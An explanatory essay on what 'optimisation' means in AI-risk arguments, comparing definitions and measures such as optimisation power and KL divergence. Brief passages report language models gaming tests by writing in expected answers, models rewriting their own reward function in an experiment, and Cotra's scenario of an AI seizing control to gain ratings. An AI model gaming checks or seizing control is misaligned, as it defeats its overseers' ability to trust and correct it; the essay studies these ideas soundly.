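# Defining optimisation in discussions of AI risk

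## What do people mean by "optimisation"?

In its broadest sense, optimisation means finding a good option among many, or moving something towards a better state. Mathematicians define it exactly, but engineers, biologists and computer scientists use the word more loosely, as do people who write about the risks of advanced AI. These writers often worry that a powerful system will optimise the world for something its makers did not want. Whether that worry is sound depends partly on what "optimise" means, and researchers have proposed several definitions since 2008.

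### The mathematical sense

A mathematical optimisation problem consists of an objective function, which assigns a number to every option, and a feasible region, which is the set of allowed options. Solving the problem means finding the option in the feasible region with the highest number (or the lowest, if the number is a cost or an error).

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) uses the square root of two as an example. We can find it by minimising the objective function (x² − 2)². A square is never negative, so the function's minimum is zero, which it reaches exactly where x² = 2. The only solution is about 1.414 if the feasible region is the positive numbers, but −1.414 is also a solution if the region is the whole number line.

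An optimisation algorithm is a procedure for searching for the problem's answer, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Flint's example uses gradient descent, which starts from a guess, say 1.0, and computes the slope of the objective function there. The slope is −4, so the function falls as x rises, and the algorithm increases x. With Flint's step size of 0.001, the guess goes from 1.0 to 1.004. The algorithm repeats these steps until the guess settles near 1.414, where the slope is zero.

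Other optimisation algorithms work quite differently. A SAT solver, for instance, looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of logical conditions. An optimisation algorithm also doesn't have to find the best point. Manning's textbook *Introduction to search and optimization* counts a near-optimal state as a success too.

### Training, evolution and the things they produce

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples fall short of what the developers want. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with a new batch. The same procedure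 found the square root of two, but here it may adjust billions of numbers at once, and nobody expects it to reach the best possible setting.

People also speak of optimisation when something improves without a written objective function. The usual example is natural selection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, describes as a process that keeps some chance mutations for reasons other than chance, and so accumulates complexity over billions of years. A factory is an intermediate case. Flint imagines engineers who judge a nail factory by how many nails it produces for the cost of its inputs. They have a measure to improve, but they improve it by rearranging machines and people, without using an algorithm.

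The product of such a process is "optimised", a word that here describes how the product was made. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, let alone one that runs as well. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster, safer and more economical cars are possible. Yudkowsky still calls it optimised, because its designers had to find a tiny part of a huge range of possible designs. The car itself need not improve anything. Similarly, a trained neural network is a product of optimisation whatever it does when run.

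### Steering the world and searching inside

*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Joar Skalse, 2019) describes people as optimisers in yet another sense, because they robustly take actions that push their environment in a certain direction. This steering sense concerns what a system does to its surroundings. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves or the final position of the pieces. Predicting where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, normally requires following every collision. Yudkowsky suggests that it is useful to think of a process as optimising when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its exact internal state.

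Another use of the word concerns what happens inside a system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. They call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimiser. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room without any such search, by turning the heating on when the room is too cold. Chess programs both search and steer, as Abram Demski (2019) points out in *Selection vs Control*, because they examine many moves internally and also have to steer one actual game to a win.

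A single AI project can involve nearly all of these at once. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) imagines a programmer who uses an optimisation algorithm to select a neural network that takes in observations, returns actions and earns a high reward in some environment. The programmer doesn't know that the network also optimises, choosing actions by how well they score on some metric. "The system optimises" could then refer to the training algorithm, to the gradual improvement of the network, to the network's effect on its environment or to the search inside it. The network has also been optimised, like the Corolla.

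### States, rankings and agents

To make the steering sense exact, researchers borrow some vocabulary from physics and economics.

The configuration space of a system is the set of all states it could be in, as described. For the square-root program, this can be as small as the set of values the current guess might take. For a ball in a valley, it is every possible combination of the ball's position and velocity. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) works with systems that follow fixed rules, such as the laws of physics, so each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory. A system can be described in more or less detail. Altair notes that the shape of the ground may be enough detail for probes rolling into a crater, whereas a rocket requires a description of how its atoms form molecules.

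A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed, without saying by how much they differ. In Altair's example, a rocket must bring samples home from another planet. Its ordering puts every state in which the samples are safe on Earth at the top and treats nearly all other states as equally bad. A rocket still on the launch pad ranks no higher than one that has exploded, even though it has better prospects, because a state's rank does not depend on what might follow it. An ordering does not require a mind, and Altair avoids the word "preference" because it suggests one. An ordering must, however, be consistent. Yudkowsky mentions that one gene variant can displace another, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A population going through this cycle is not moving up any ranking, and he concludes that the changes cannot be interpreted as optimisation.

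A utility function also assigns outcomes numbers that show how much better one is than another. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an average utility of 5, so getting the middle outcome for certain is better. If the middle outcome had a utility of 1 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the coin toss would be better. A ranking alone therefore cannot settle choices that involve chance. Altair argues that measuring optimisation does not require settling them, since it is enough to know whether the state has moved up the ranking.

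An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some accounts also require beliefs about the world, a model of what one's own actions will do, or an explicit objective. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page from a research group that studies the mathematics of AI agents, treats agents as a special type of optimisation process. On this view, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as optimisation, though the ball is not trying to get there. It is also hard to say which part of the ball and valley would be the optimiser. Dovetail's *Optimizer* warns against assuming that all optimisation is done by some distinct thing.

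### What a definition has to do

Arguments about AI risk need the steering sense of "optimisation" because the harm they describe happens in the world. A program could solve enormous mathematical problems and change nothing outside its own memory except the answer on a screen. Yudkowsky claims that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argues that it is sufficient because a machine whose actions kill everyone is just as harmful if it is "not really intelligent", and necessary because a machine that can steer the future only weakly can do neither much harm nor much good. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since a system on which many people rely could do great damage by breaking down. But Yudkowsky worries about scenarios in which the AI succeeds at something, and for those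 the right questions are how strongly it steers and towards what.

Researchers also need a definition of optimising systems before they can prove theorems about them. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* observes that the case for existential risk from AI has so far rested on conceptual arguments, and proposes to turn many parts of those arguments into mathematical theorems.

A definition of optimisation should at least classify the clear cases correctly. A person building a house should count as part of a system that optimises, and billiard balls scattering across a table should not. This is harder than it looks because, as Dovetail's *Defining optimization* points out, one could take any trajectory and declare that the system was optimising for its exact outcome. By that standard, the billiard balls would be perfect optimisers. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reasonable reply, which is that a claim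 about a system's goal and capability should shorten the description of what the system will do later. A goal read off the result afterwards does not shorten that description.

The definition must also apply to physical systems, which may have no written objective function. Flint's essay starts from this difficulty, and Flint asks what a computer program that solves an optimisation problem has in common with a team of people who build a house. Dovetail notes that the laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, which roughly means that a trajectory eventually spreads through the whole configuration space and settles nowhere. Under such laws, a definition that required permanent success would exclude everything, so optimisation may have to be something that a system does for a while.

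A definition should also allow for degrees of optimisation. Flint compares a ball rolling down a valley with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball on its own stops there, while the robot lifts its ball over. A yes-or-no definition would not distinguish between these two systems, or between either of them and an AI capable of reshaping an economy.

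Ideally, one could check a system against the definition before running it. Filan worried that people might write code containing optimisers without realising it. If such a system were dangerous, running it to find out would be a poor safeguard. Dovetail treats defining optimisation and detecting it as separate tasks, since a definition might settle in principle whether a system is optimising but give no practical way to find out. The group therefore also looks for workable methods, perhaps approximate ones, to estimate the optimisation's strength and target.

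These demands are hard to satisfy together. Anyone can observe a system's effects on its surroundings, but only once it is running. An engineer could in principle inspect its internal structure beforehand, but very different structures can steer towards the same outcome, so a definition that names one will miss the others.

### The main proposals

Optimisation has no generally accepted formal definition. Dovetail says this of the sense relevant to agent foundations, the field that looks for a mathematical theory of agents, and adds that researchers do not agree on the intuitive idea either. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes the field as lacking a shared set of concepts and methods, which is why so many of its open problems are about finding a definition. Most of the discussion has taken place on the online forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Optimization* lists theoretical contributions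 as recent as December 2025.

The oldest proposal still in regular use is Yudkowsky's, from 2008, which measures optimisation by how unlikely an equally good or better outcome would have been by default. In August 2018 Filan offered a test rather than a definition, pointing out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably yet hardly seems to be optimising anything. Hubinger and colleagues made internal search the criterion in 2019. That June, Demski proposed splitting the concept into selection, where a process can try many options and compare them, and control, where it gets only one path through the world. Skalse drew a related distinction two months later, between running an optimisation algorithm and optimising one's environment. In June 2020 Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends towards a small target set from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances,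 without singling out an optimiser within it. In March 2023 Altair went back to Yudkowsky's approach and described optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering over time, which doesn't require anything in the system to be an agent or carry out a search.

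## How does loose use of the word mislead arguments about AI risk?

When a word has several senses, someone can start an argument with one and finish with another. The premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation, and it is easy to make with "optimise" because several of the word's senses often apply to the same AI project.

*Optimization & AI Risk*, an exploratory forum post, sums up the danger of AI as "intelligence is optimization, and (too much) optimization is bad". It uses "optimisation" to mean squeezing the world into improbable states, and equates a person's capacity for this with their intelligence, money or power. In that sense the slogan is partly right, since a world that one person has squeezed hard is probably not one that other people would have chosen. But in the mathematical sense, a program can optimise a great deal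 without leaving anyone worse off. The post concedes in a footnote that badly specified goals may be part of the trouble.

Four more specific inferences go wrong in a similar way. Adding a premise can repair each one, but that premise needs its own evidence.

### "An optimiser trained it, so it optimises the training objective"

- Premise: a training algorithm optimised this network for a certain objective.
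- Conclusion: the network optimises for that objective.

The word describes what the algorithm did to the network's parameters in the premise, but what the network does to its surroundings in the conclusion. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) calls the first "optimised" and the second "optimising".

The inference is most tempting in reinforcement learning, where an AI system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm makes the system more likely to repeat actions that scored highly. Textbooks often say that such a system learns to maximise its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that this gets the role of reward wrong. On his account, reward changes the system, and what the system ends up pursuing depends on which of its computations the reward happened to strengthen.

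Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose a developer trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that came just before it, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The AI may later work out that it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason it would want to. Pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to do so again, so an AI that cares about tidying up would expect to tidy less afterwards and would leave the button alone.

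One objection is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness. Selection for reward also favours whatever reliably goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for heading towards red objects as strongly as it selects for earning reward. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms will arrive at the reward-maximising policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), but the proofs rely on unrealistic conditions, such as trying every action. An AI that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner says that if the proofs applied to people, the brain's learning algorithm could force anyone to cross the world for cocaine.

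The essay's title is ambiguous in much the same way as the claim it attacks. One commenter points out that a learning algorithm and the policy it produces can have different targets, so "the" optimisation target is unclear until we specify which of the two we mean. Similarly, a biologist can say that evolution optimises for genetic fitness without implying that people do. Another reply, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, accepts Turner's claims as true and important but narrows them. Its title draws attention to the researchers, who do want systems that score well.

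Turner has narrowed the claim too. In 2023 he added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* to clarify that it was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly rather than having it plan with a model of the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to plan for maximum reward, would be a reward optimiser on his account. Turner had also assumed in 2022 that a system would learn about reward late in training, if at all, but language models read about it before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

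Language models sometimes cheat on tests, for example by writing in the answers that the tests expect instead of writing a working program. Some critics think this has already refuted Turner, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Turner's definition depends on a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. The cheating model never faced that choice, since a real solution would also have earned the reward but was harder. In a 2024 experiment by Anthropic, models that could rewrite their own reward function did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which gives Turner some support, at least for models of that time.

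While training continues, a model that pursues reward may look the same as one that pursues what earns it. Commenters have argued over whether a model whose reward depends on how many times it writes the letter "e" maximises reward or only "e"s. It behaves the same either way until someone announces that the rule now favours the letter "a", when only a reward maximiser would have a reason to switch. *Two notions of a goal* adds that a system whose training ends before release only optimises its actions from then on. People, and any AI that goes on learning, learn and optimise their actions at the same time, which makes the two processes easier to confuse.

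The inference needs the further premise that this kind of training usually produces systems that pursue the training objective itself, rather than something that merely correlated with it during training. That may be true of only some methods. Optimists need to be careful here too. If training a network to be helpful meant that it aimed at being helpful, much of the worry about AI would disappear. Hubinger and colleagues worry partly because the inference fails, since a trained model might pursue an objective its developers never chose.

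### "It optimises a simulated wing, so it would optimise real ones"

- Premise: this program optimises aircraft wings in a fluid simulator.
- Premise: a powerful enough optimiser will change the world to get what it optimises for.
- Conclusion: a powerful enough version of this program would change the world to get better wings.

The premise about the simulator concerns a search through designs in a computer's memory. The premise about power is plausible only for something that steers the world, so the meaning of "optimisation" changes between the two premises.

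A commenter on LessWrong used the wing-design program to argue against replacing the word "intelligence" with "really powerful optimization process" for all AI. The commenter accepted the phrase for the frightening kind of AI, which they considered a small and hypothetical part of the field. The program finds a good design by running its simulator an enormous number of times. Nobody can run that many trials on real wings, so a system that aimed at better real wings would need a model of the world, a way to connect its symbols to actual objects, and a way to build the wing. The other person in the exchange replied that the phrase was meant for a process that modifies its environment to achieve a predetermined result more effectively. The commenter answered that this assumes the conclusion, because no existing AI fits the description. In other words, the definition describes a dangerous class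 of systems but gives no reason to expect that a wing-design program, or a faster one, will belong to it.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, explains the difference with a pile of rocks. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock that does not outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, they can test the rocks one at a time, throw away any that are too heavy and keep the heaviest of the others so far. Wentworth calls this search in the territory. They could also weigh every rock, type the weights into a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers, which is search in a map. Someone must then find the winning rock in the pile, which could be difficult if nobody labelled the rocks. The wing program stops before this last step.

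People who search in a map can make the map before they know what they will need it for, and then reuse it. The same spreadsheet can help them find the lightest rock, or several rocks that together weigh a given amount. But searching in the territory relies on fewer assumptions, since the balance only has to compare two rocks correctly, whereas a spreadsheet may contain errors. Wentworth suggests that search in a map seems more powerful and more agent-like because maps generalise to new tasks.

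But this distinction does not separate safe systems from dangerous ones. Wentworth puts the route finder in Google Maps in the same group as a person making a plan, and a thermostat in the same group as a heat-seeking missile. Some commenters also doubt that the line is sharp, since a map is a physical object too, and a missile might use GPS to get near its target and sensors for the last stretch. What happens to the result of the search matters more for the wing argument. If engineers build the wing, the program has affected the world, but only through people who could have looked at the design and rejected it.

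The missing premise is that the program chooses its outputs for their expected effects on real wings, and has some means of bringing those effects about. A larger computer provides neither. Developers might provide both, since customers will often pay more for a system that does the work than for one that makes suggestions. I think an argument based on that incentive is much better, but it depends on what companies will choose to build and very little on the power of the search.

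### "It is highly optimised, so it is an optimiser"

- Premise: evolution, training or design has made this thing extremely good at something.
- Conclusion: it is an optimiser.

"Highly optimised" describes how something came about, while "optimiser" describes what it does now. The inference about training objectives depends on the assumption that a trained network pursues something, but a highly optimised system may not pursue anything at all.

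The design of a Toyota Corolla is optimised, but nobody concludes that the car has goals. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the car counts as optimised relative to people's goals. It is easier to make the mistake of inferring goals from optimisation with a neural network, because a network produces behaviour by itself once someone switches it on.

Living things are harder to classify. A bacterium moves in all directions but gradually drifts towards more sugar, growing and dividing on the way. A commenter on LessWrong compares it with a bubble in boiling water, which also grows, divides and drifts, though towards the surface. Another replies that the bacterium, unlike the bubble, measures the sugar around it and changes its behaviour accordingly. A third reserves "optimiser" for animals that plan with an internal picture of their surroundings, and regards the bacterium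 as merely a product of evolution. They could all accept that evolution has optimised the bacterium very thoroughly, but that wouldn't settle whether the bacterium is itself an optimiser.

The extra premise would be that only an optimiser could perform this well, which is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Fixed responses may be enough for a network with one fixed task. Wentworth argues that a general model of its surroundings is more useful to a network that receives its task only at the last moment, but a network can have such a model without searching it for plans. Hubinger and colleagues don't rely on the inference from good performance to optimisation. They ask under what circumstances training will produce mesa-optimisers, which implies that it sometimes won't.

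### "It achieved a great deal, so it must have searched hard"

- Premise: the system brought about a result that would have been extremely unlikely by default.
- Conclusion: the system searched very hard for it.

The premise is about what Yudkowsky calls optimisation power, which depends on how rarely an equally good outcome would have turned up otherwise, but the conclusion is about effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, who admits to having thought sloppily about the two for years, describes power as what an observer sees when minds affect the world, however those minds work. Effort, also called "optimization pressure", depends heavily on the search method and is something like the number of rounds multiplied by the work each round takes.

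Another commenter there compares a landscape that has a single hill with one that has many. If the landscapes are the same size and their highest points are equally hard to hit at random, reaching either point takes the same optimisation power. But a climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of the single hill, whereas among many hills the same climber will probably end up on a minor peak. A reply treats this as a difference in effort, which depends on who is searching, since one mind may easily solve a problem that another may be unable to solve. Someone else objected that Yudkowsky's measure leaves out the number of trials, and asked why it should be called "power".

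A system can achieve a lot with little effort if somebody did the work earlier. Researchers have written a program that provably plays draughts (checkers) without error from the starting position. With a complete table of the right moves, such a program would barely need to search. A summary of Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" distinguishes more generally between direct optimisation, where a system works out each answer when it needs it, and amortised optimisation, where most of the effort goes into learning beforehand how to produce good answers quickly. The summary recommends treating these as two ends of a spectrum. Money is another way to avoid effort. Someone who buys a phone gets an astronomically improbable arrangement of matter without much thought, because they have paid engineers to do the thinking.

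Inferring little effort from small results would be just as wrong. The commenter who raised the wing example also imagines two AI systems with identical goals, which include leaving the world much as it would have been without them. The faster system can consider more plans, so it may find ways to achieve its other goals with less disturbance. An observer who judged by visible changes would then think the faster system was weaker.

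A system's achievements show that it searched hard only if it had no easier route, such as stored answers, other people's work or luck. This matters for AI risk because one version of Goodhart's law holds that the harder a system optimises an imperfect measure, the worse the unintended consequences tend to be. If "harder" means more search, the danger grows because a system that looks through a vast number of new plans is more likely to find one that satisfies the measure in a way nobody foresaw. A system that reuses well-tested solutions could therefore achieve a great deal without much of this danger.

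### Is the case for AI risk a word game?

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner makes a much broader accusation, that much of the case for expecting accidents with AI comes down to "subtle word games". The essay begins with an old memo about AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". The memo advised them to call the main loop of such a program G0034 and then try to convince people that G0034 understands something. Turner thinks that "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "optimization pressure" mislead people in the same way, and estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours because of such words.

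The main critic in the comments agreed that the terms are suggestive and that this is bad, but thought this was hardly any evidence that the case for AI risk depends on them. Turner replied that he believed this stronger claim separately and hadn't meant the essay to support it. The essay therefore offers little argument for its most striking claim, and the only way to assess that claim is to take a particular argument, replace the suggestive terms, and see whether the argument still holds.

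They discussed one by Ajeya Cotra, about what could happen if developers trained a powerful AI system on human feedback without special precautions. In outline, training strengthens whatever earns good ratings, and the system comes to pursue good ratings or something closely connected with them. Once people can no longer stop it, seizing control is the surest way to get more. Turner thought that the argument leaned heavily on "reward", and that without the word there would be less reason to single out particular long-term goals. The critic proposed replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and thought the argument would stand just as well. (The critic did doubt the scenario for a different reason, which is that developers could train another copy of the model to watch for bad actions.)

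I think the critic is right that the argument survives. But the substitution also exposes the step Turner complained about, from the fact that training strengthened whatever led to good ratings to the claim that the system will want good ratings, or something like them, for the long term. That claim is a prediction about how a system will behave in circumstances unlike its training, and the argument can be no stronger than the evidence for it. The word "reward" makes the prediction look more like a matter of definition.

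If the four inferences are reworded without "optimisation", the one about training objectives is still a hypothesis that someone could test. So is the one about highly optimised things, if it is limited to tasks that are hard to do without search. The wing inference is no longer plausible, because few people would believe that a program which finds good shapes in a simulator will start interfering with factories when it runs on a faster computer. The inference about effort also fails, because the rewording makes it clear that a rare result may have taken little effort to produce.

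An example is sometimes clearer than a new phrase. The claim that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" is hard to assess. One commenter gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and that could always make more by using resources it has not yet turned into shoes. A sceptic can then say what seems wrong, perhaps that nothing like current AI will "want" shoes in the relevant way. Another commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* would like people to use the word "optimize" less often and instead describe the feedback loop, including its steps, when it operates and what else it affects.

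Policing every word would be a mistake, though. One researcher in the same thread uses "expectation" for a weighted average and doesn't want to explain each time that it involves no inner anticipation. Long replacements can also give a false impression that someone understands the thing they describe. Often a writer need only state the sense once. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examines when optimising a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, could lead to worse behaviour. It defines "optimising" as running a search process that yields a sequence of candidate policies, whether or not it ever finds the best one. Given that definition, readers should not mistake the claim for one about what the policies themselves pursue.

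### Does "steering" remove the ambiguity?

Yudkowsky also used the verb "steer" from the start. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he predicts that a powerful intelligence will "steer reality" towards outcomes that it ranks higher. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes steering a central idea and divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it.

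This is an improvement, because "steering" refers to effects on the world. The wing program steers nothing outside its computer, and a thing doesn't steer just because evolution or a designer made it well. The verb helps less with the other two inferences. Someone can still argue that because developers steered a network towards an objective, the network must steer towards the same one, or that a system which steered events a long way must have worked hard. "Steering" can also mislead in a new way, since a driver normally has a destination in mind. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room without thinking about it, and we can't tell from the verb alone whether an AI system would work more like the driver or the thermostat.

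## Can optimisation be measured by how unlikely the outcome is?

Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal measures optimisation by how unlikely an equally good or better outcome would have been by default. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a preference ordering and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation took place. The optimisation power of an outcome x is

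OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability under the default distribution. The answer is in bits.

Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely by default and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the default probability, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even for results far less likely than one in a trillion, such as getting a play as good as one of Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book at random.

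Yudkowsky offers the formula as an ideal to approximate and doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He also sketches a version that scores a plan by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. Under that version, a good plan scores well even if bad luck leads to a poor outcome, but calculating the score requires a utility function.

### When is something an optimiser at all?

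A high score alone doesn't show that anything was optimising, because someone may have chosen the goal after seeing the result. Any exact sequence of thirty fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so it scores 30 bits relative to a mind that wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore sets two conditions.

The first is compression. The hypothesis that the system has a goal must shorten the description of events by more bits than it takes to state what the system wants and how powerful it is. Spelling out the jumbled sequence as a goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the results, so it shortens nothing. If we don't know the goal beforehand, we have to use some of the evidence to infer the goal and the system's power. Only the remaining evidence can show that the hypothesis predicts anything.

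The other condition is that there is no better description that leaves out goals. A coin that always lands heads passes the compression test, but "it always lands heads" predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" does. Yudkowsky thinks goals are the better explanation when we can disturb a system in ways that stop us from predicting its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Deep Blue meets this condition for a human opponent.

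It wouldn't meet the condition for everyone. A mind that could follow every step of Deep Blue's program, or every neuron in a human brain, might not find it useful to talk about goals. Yudkowsky accepts this and says the condition is more about what an observer can know than about physics.

He also claims that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter objected that this resembles a common mistake about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if only chance was at work. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. Chance produces a result of 10 bits or more only one time in 1,024, but a result of exactly 10 bits is still evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done much better. The commenter is right that we need to compare the probability of the actual outcome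 with and without an optimiser, and a score in bits gives only part of that comparison.

### The best of many random draws

A simple form of selection is to draw n outcomes at random from the default distribution and keep the best. AI developers do this with language models when they generate n answers to a question, score each with a reward function and use the highest-scoring one. How many bits of optimisation is this?

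Assume that outcomes vary continuously, so there are no ties. For each draw, let q be the default probability of doing at least as well. A tenth of draws fall in the top tenth, a third in the top third and so on, so q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the draw's optimisation power is −ln q. It exceeds t only if q is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). Optimisation power therefore follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 nat.

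The best of the n draws therefore corresponds to the longest-lasting of n such components. With n components running, the first failure comes after a time of 1/n on average. The others are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) on average, and this continues until the last component fails. The expected optimisation power of the best draw is the sum of these waiting times:

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats.

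This sum, the harmonic number, is 1 nat (1.44 bits) for a single draw and about 7.51 nats (10.8 bits) for the best of 1,024 draws.

Machine learning researchers usually measure selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, we take the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, take the logarithm, and average over outcomes from the new distribution. Consider an outcome that is better than a fraction v of default draws. Best-of-n selection makes it n × v^(n−1) times as likely as before, since any of the n draws could produce it and the other n − 1 must all be worse. The divergence is therefore ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln v. For each single draw, −ln v also behaves like the lifetime of a component, but now the best draw has the shortest lifetime, which averages 1/n. So

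KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Mroueh (2024) proves this formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, using the same reduction to exponential lifetimes. The table gives both measures in bits and also shows the effect of keeping the worst draw.

| Draws (n) | Average OP, keeping the best | Average OP, keeping the worst | KL divergence, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
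| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3.92 | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.84 | 0.02 | 4.58 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 0.001 | 8.56 |

A single draw involves no selection, so the KL divergence is 0, as it should be. The average optimisation power, however, is 1.44 bits, because a random outcome is nearly always better than some others. A small positive score is therefore no sign of optimisation. Subtracting 1.44 bits from every optimisation power score would correct the zero point, but the best of 1,024 draws would still score 9.39 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 8.56 bits.

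A more fundamental difference is that optimisation power depends on a preference ordering and KL divergence doesn't. Keeping the worst of 1,024 draws gives the same KL divergence as keeping the best, but almost no optimisation power. KL divergence measures how much the selection changed the odds, while optimisation power measures how rarely chance would have done as well. A claim that a process applied "10 bits of optimisation" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

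The two measures nearly agree when someone keeps drawing samples until one falls in a chosen subset. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), which treats the KL divergence as the amount of optimisation, considers this case. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's default probability. If the subset is the best 1/1,024 of outcomes, the divergence is 10 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 10 bits for an outcome that only just qualifies, but the average score for accepted outcomes is 11.44 bits because most are better than that.

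The KL formula also fails when there are only a few possible outcomes. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is better. Selection can at most make 1 certain, a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. Several earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound in such cases. The formula is a good approximation when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice.

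Even a correct divergence does not determine how much the selection improved the results. In experiments on tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before further optimisation of an imperfect reward made the true results worse. Best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. At small divergences, however, it produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does, so equal divergences need not bring equal improvements. More worryingly, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that penalising divergence may not stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. If very large errors are common enough, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward and still be no more useful than the model they started from.

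### Improbable compared with what?

The score depends heavily on the default distribution. As mattmacdermott (2023) explains in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, we can take this to be our beliefs about what would happen if the system didn't act, or if it took some default action. A comment on the post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If we think the room had only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If we just count the two states, tidy and untidy, as equally likely, it scores 1 bit for the same work.

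Counting states leads to even odder results when the list of outcomes is long. Another commenter imagines a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics still hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers the first outcome would get an enormous score for doing nothing. A sensible default distribution gives the other outcomes almost no probability, but then the score depends mostly on the knowledge of physics used to choose the distribution.

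People already use different defaults without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that we tend to ignore solutions that seem obvious to us, even ones a chimpanzee would struggle to find, because we compare them with what an ordinary person would do rather than with random noise. He thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers may think of all its victories as the result of one achievement, writing the program, while a measure that starts afresh with each game would count each victory as the machine's achievement.

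One critic in the same discussion imagines two adjacent buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco. If we score each result by how few possible worlds are at least as good, the first button scores vastly more. A different default would shrink the gap. If the alternative was to press one of the buttons at random, the best world would have a default probability of 1/2 and score 1 bit, while the taco would score 0. But the choice of default then looks even more arbitrary, since the buttons haven't changed.

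The critic also thinks that getting a taco should take more optimisation in a desert than in Berkeley. The measure can give this result if its default distribution depends on the surroundings, because tacos seldom turn up in deserts. The critic replies that working out how likely things are to happen by default in each place is "the entire problem". It amounts to knowing which results are hard to achieve, which is more or less what the measure was supposed to help us find out.

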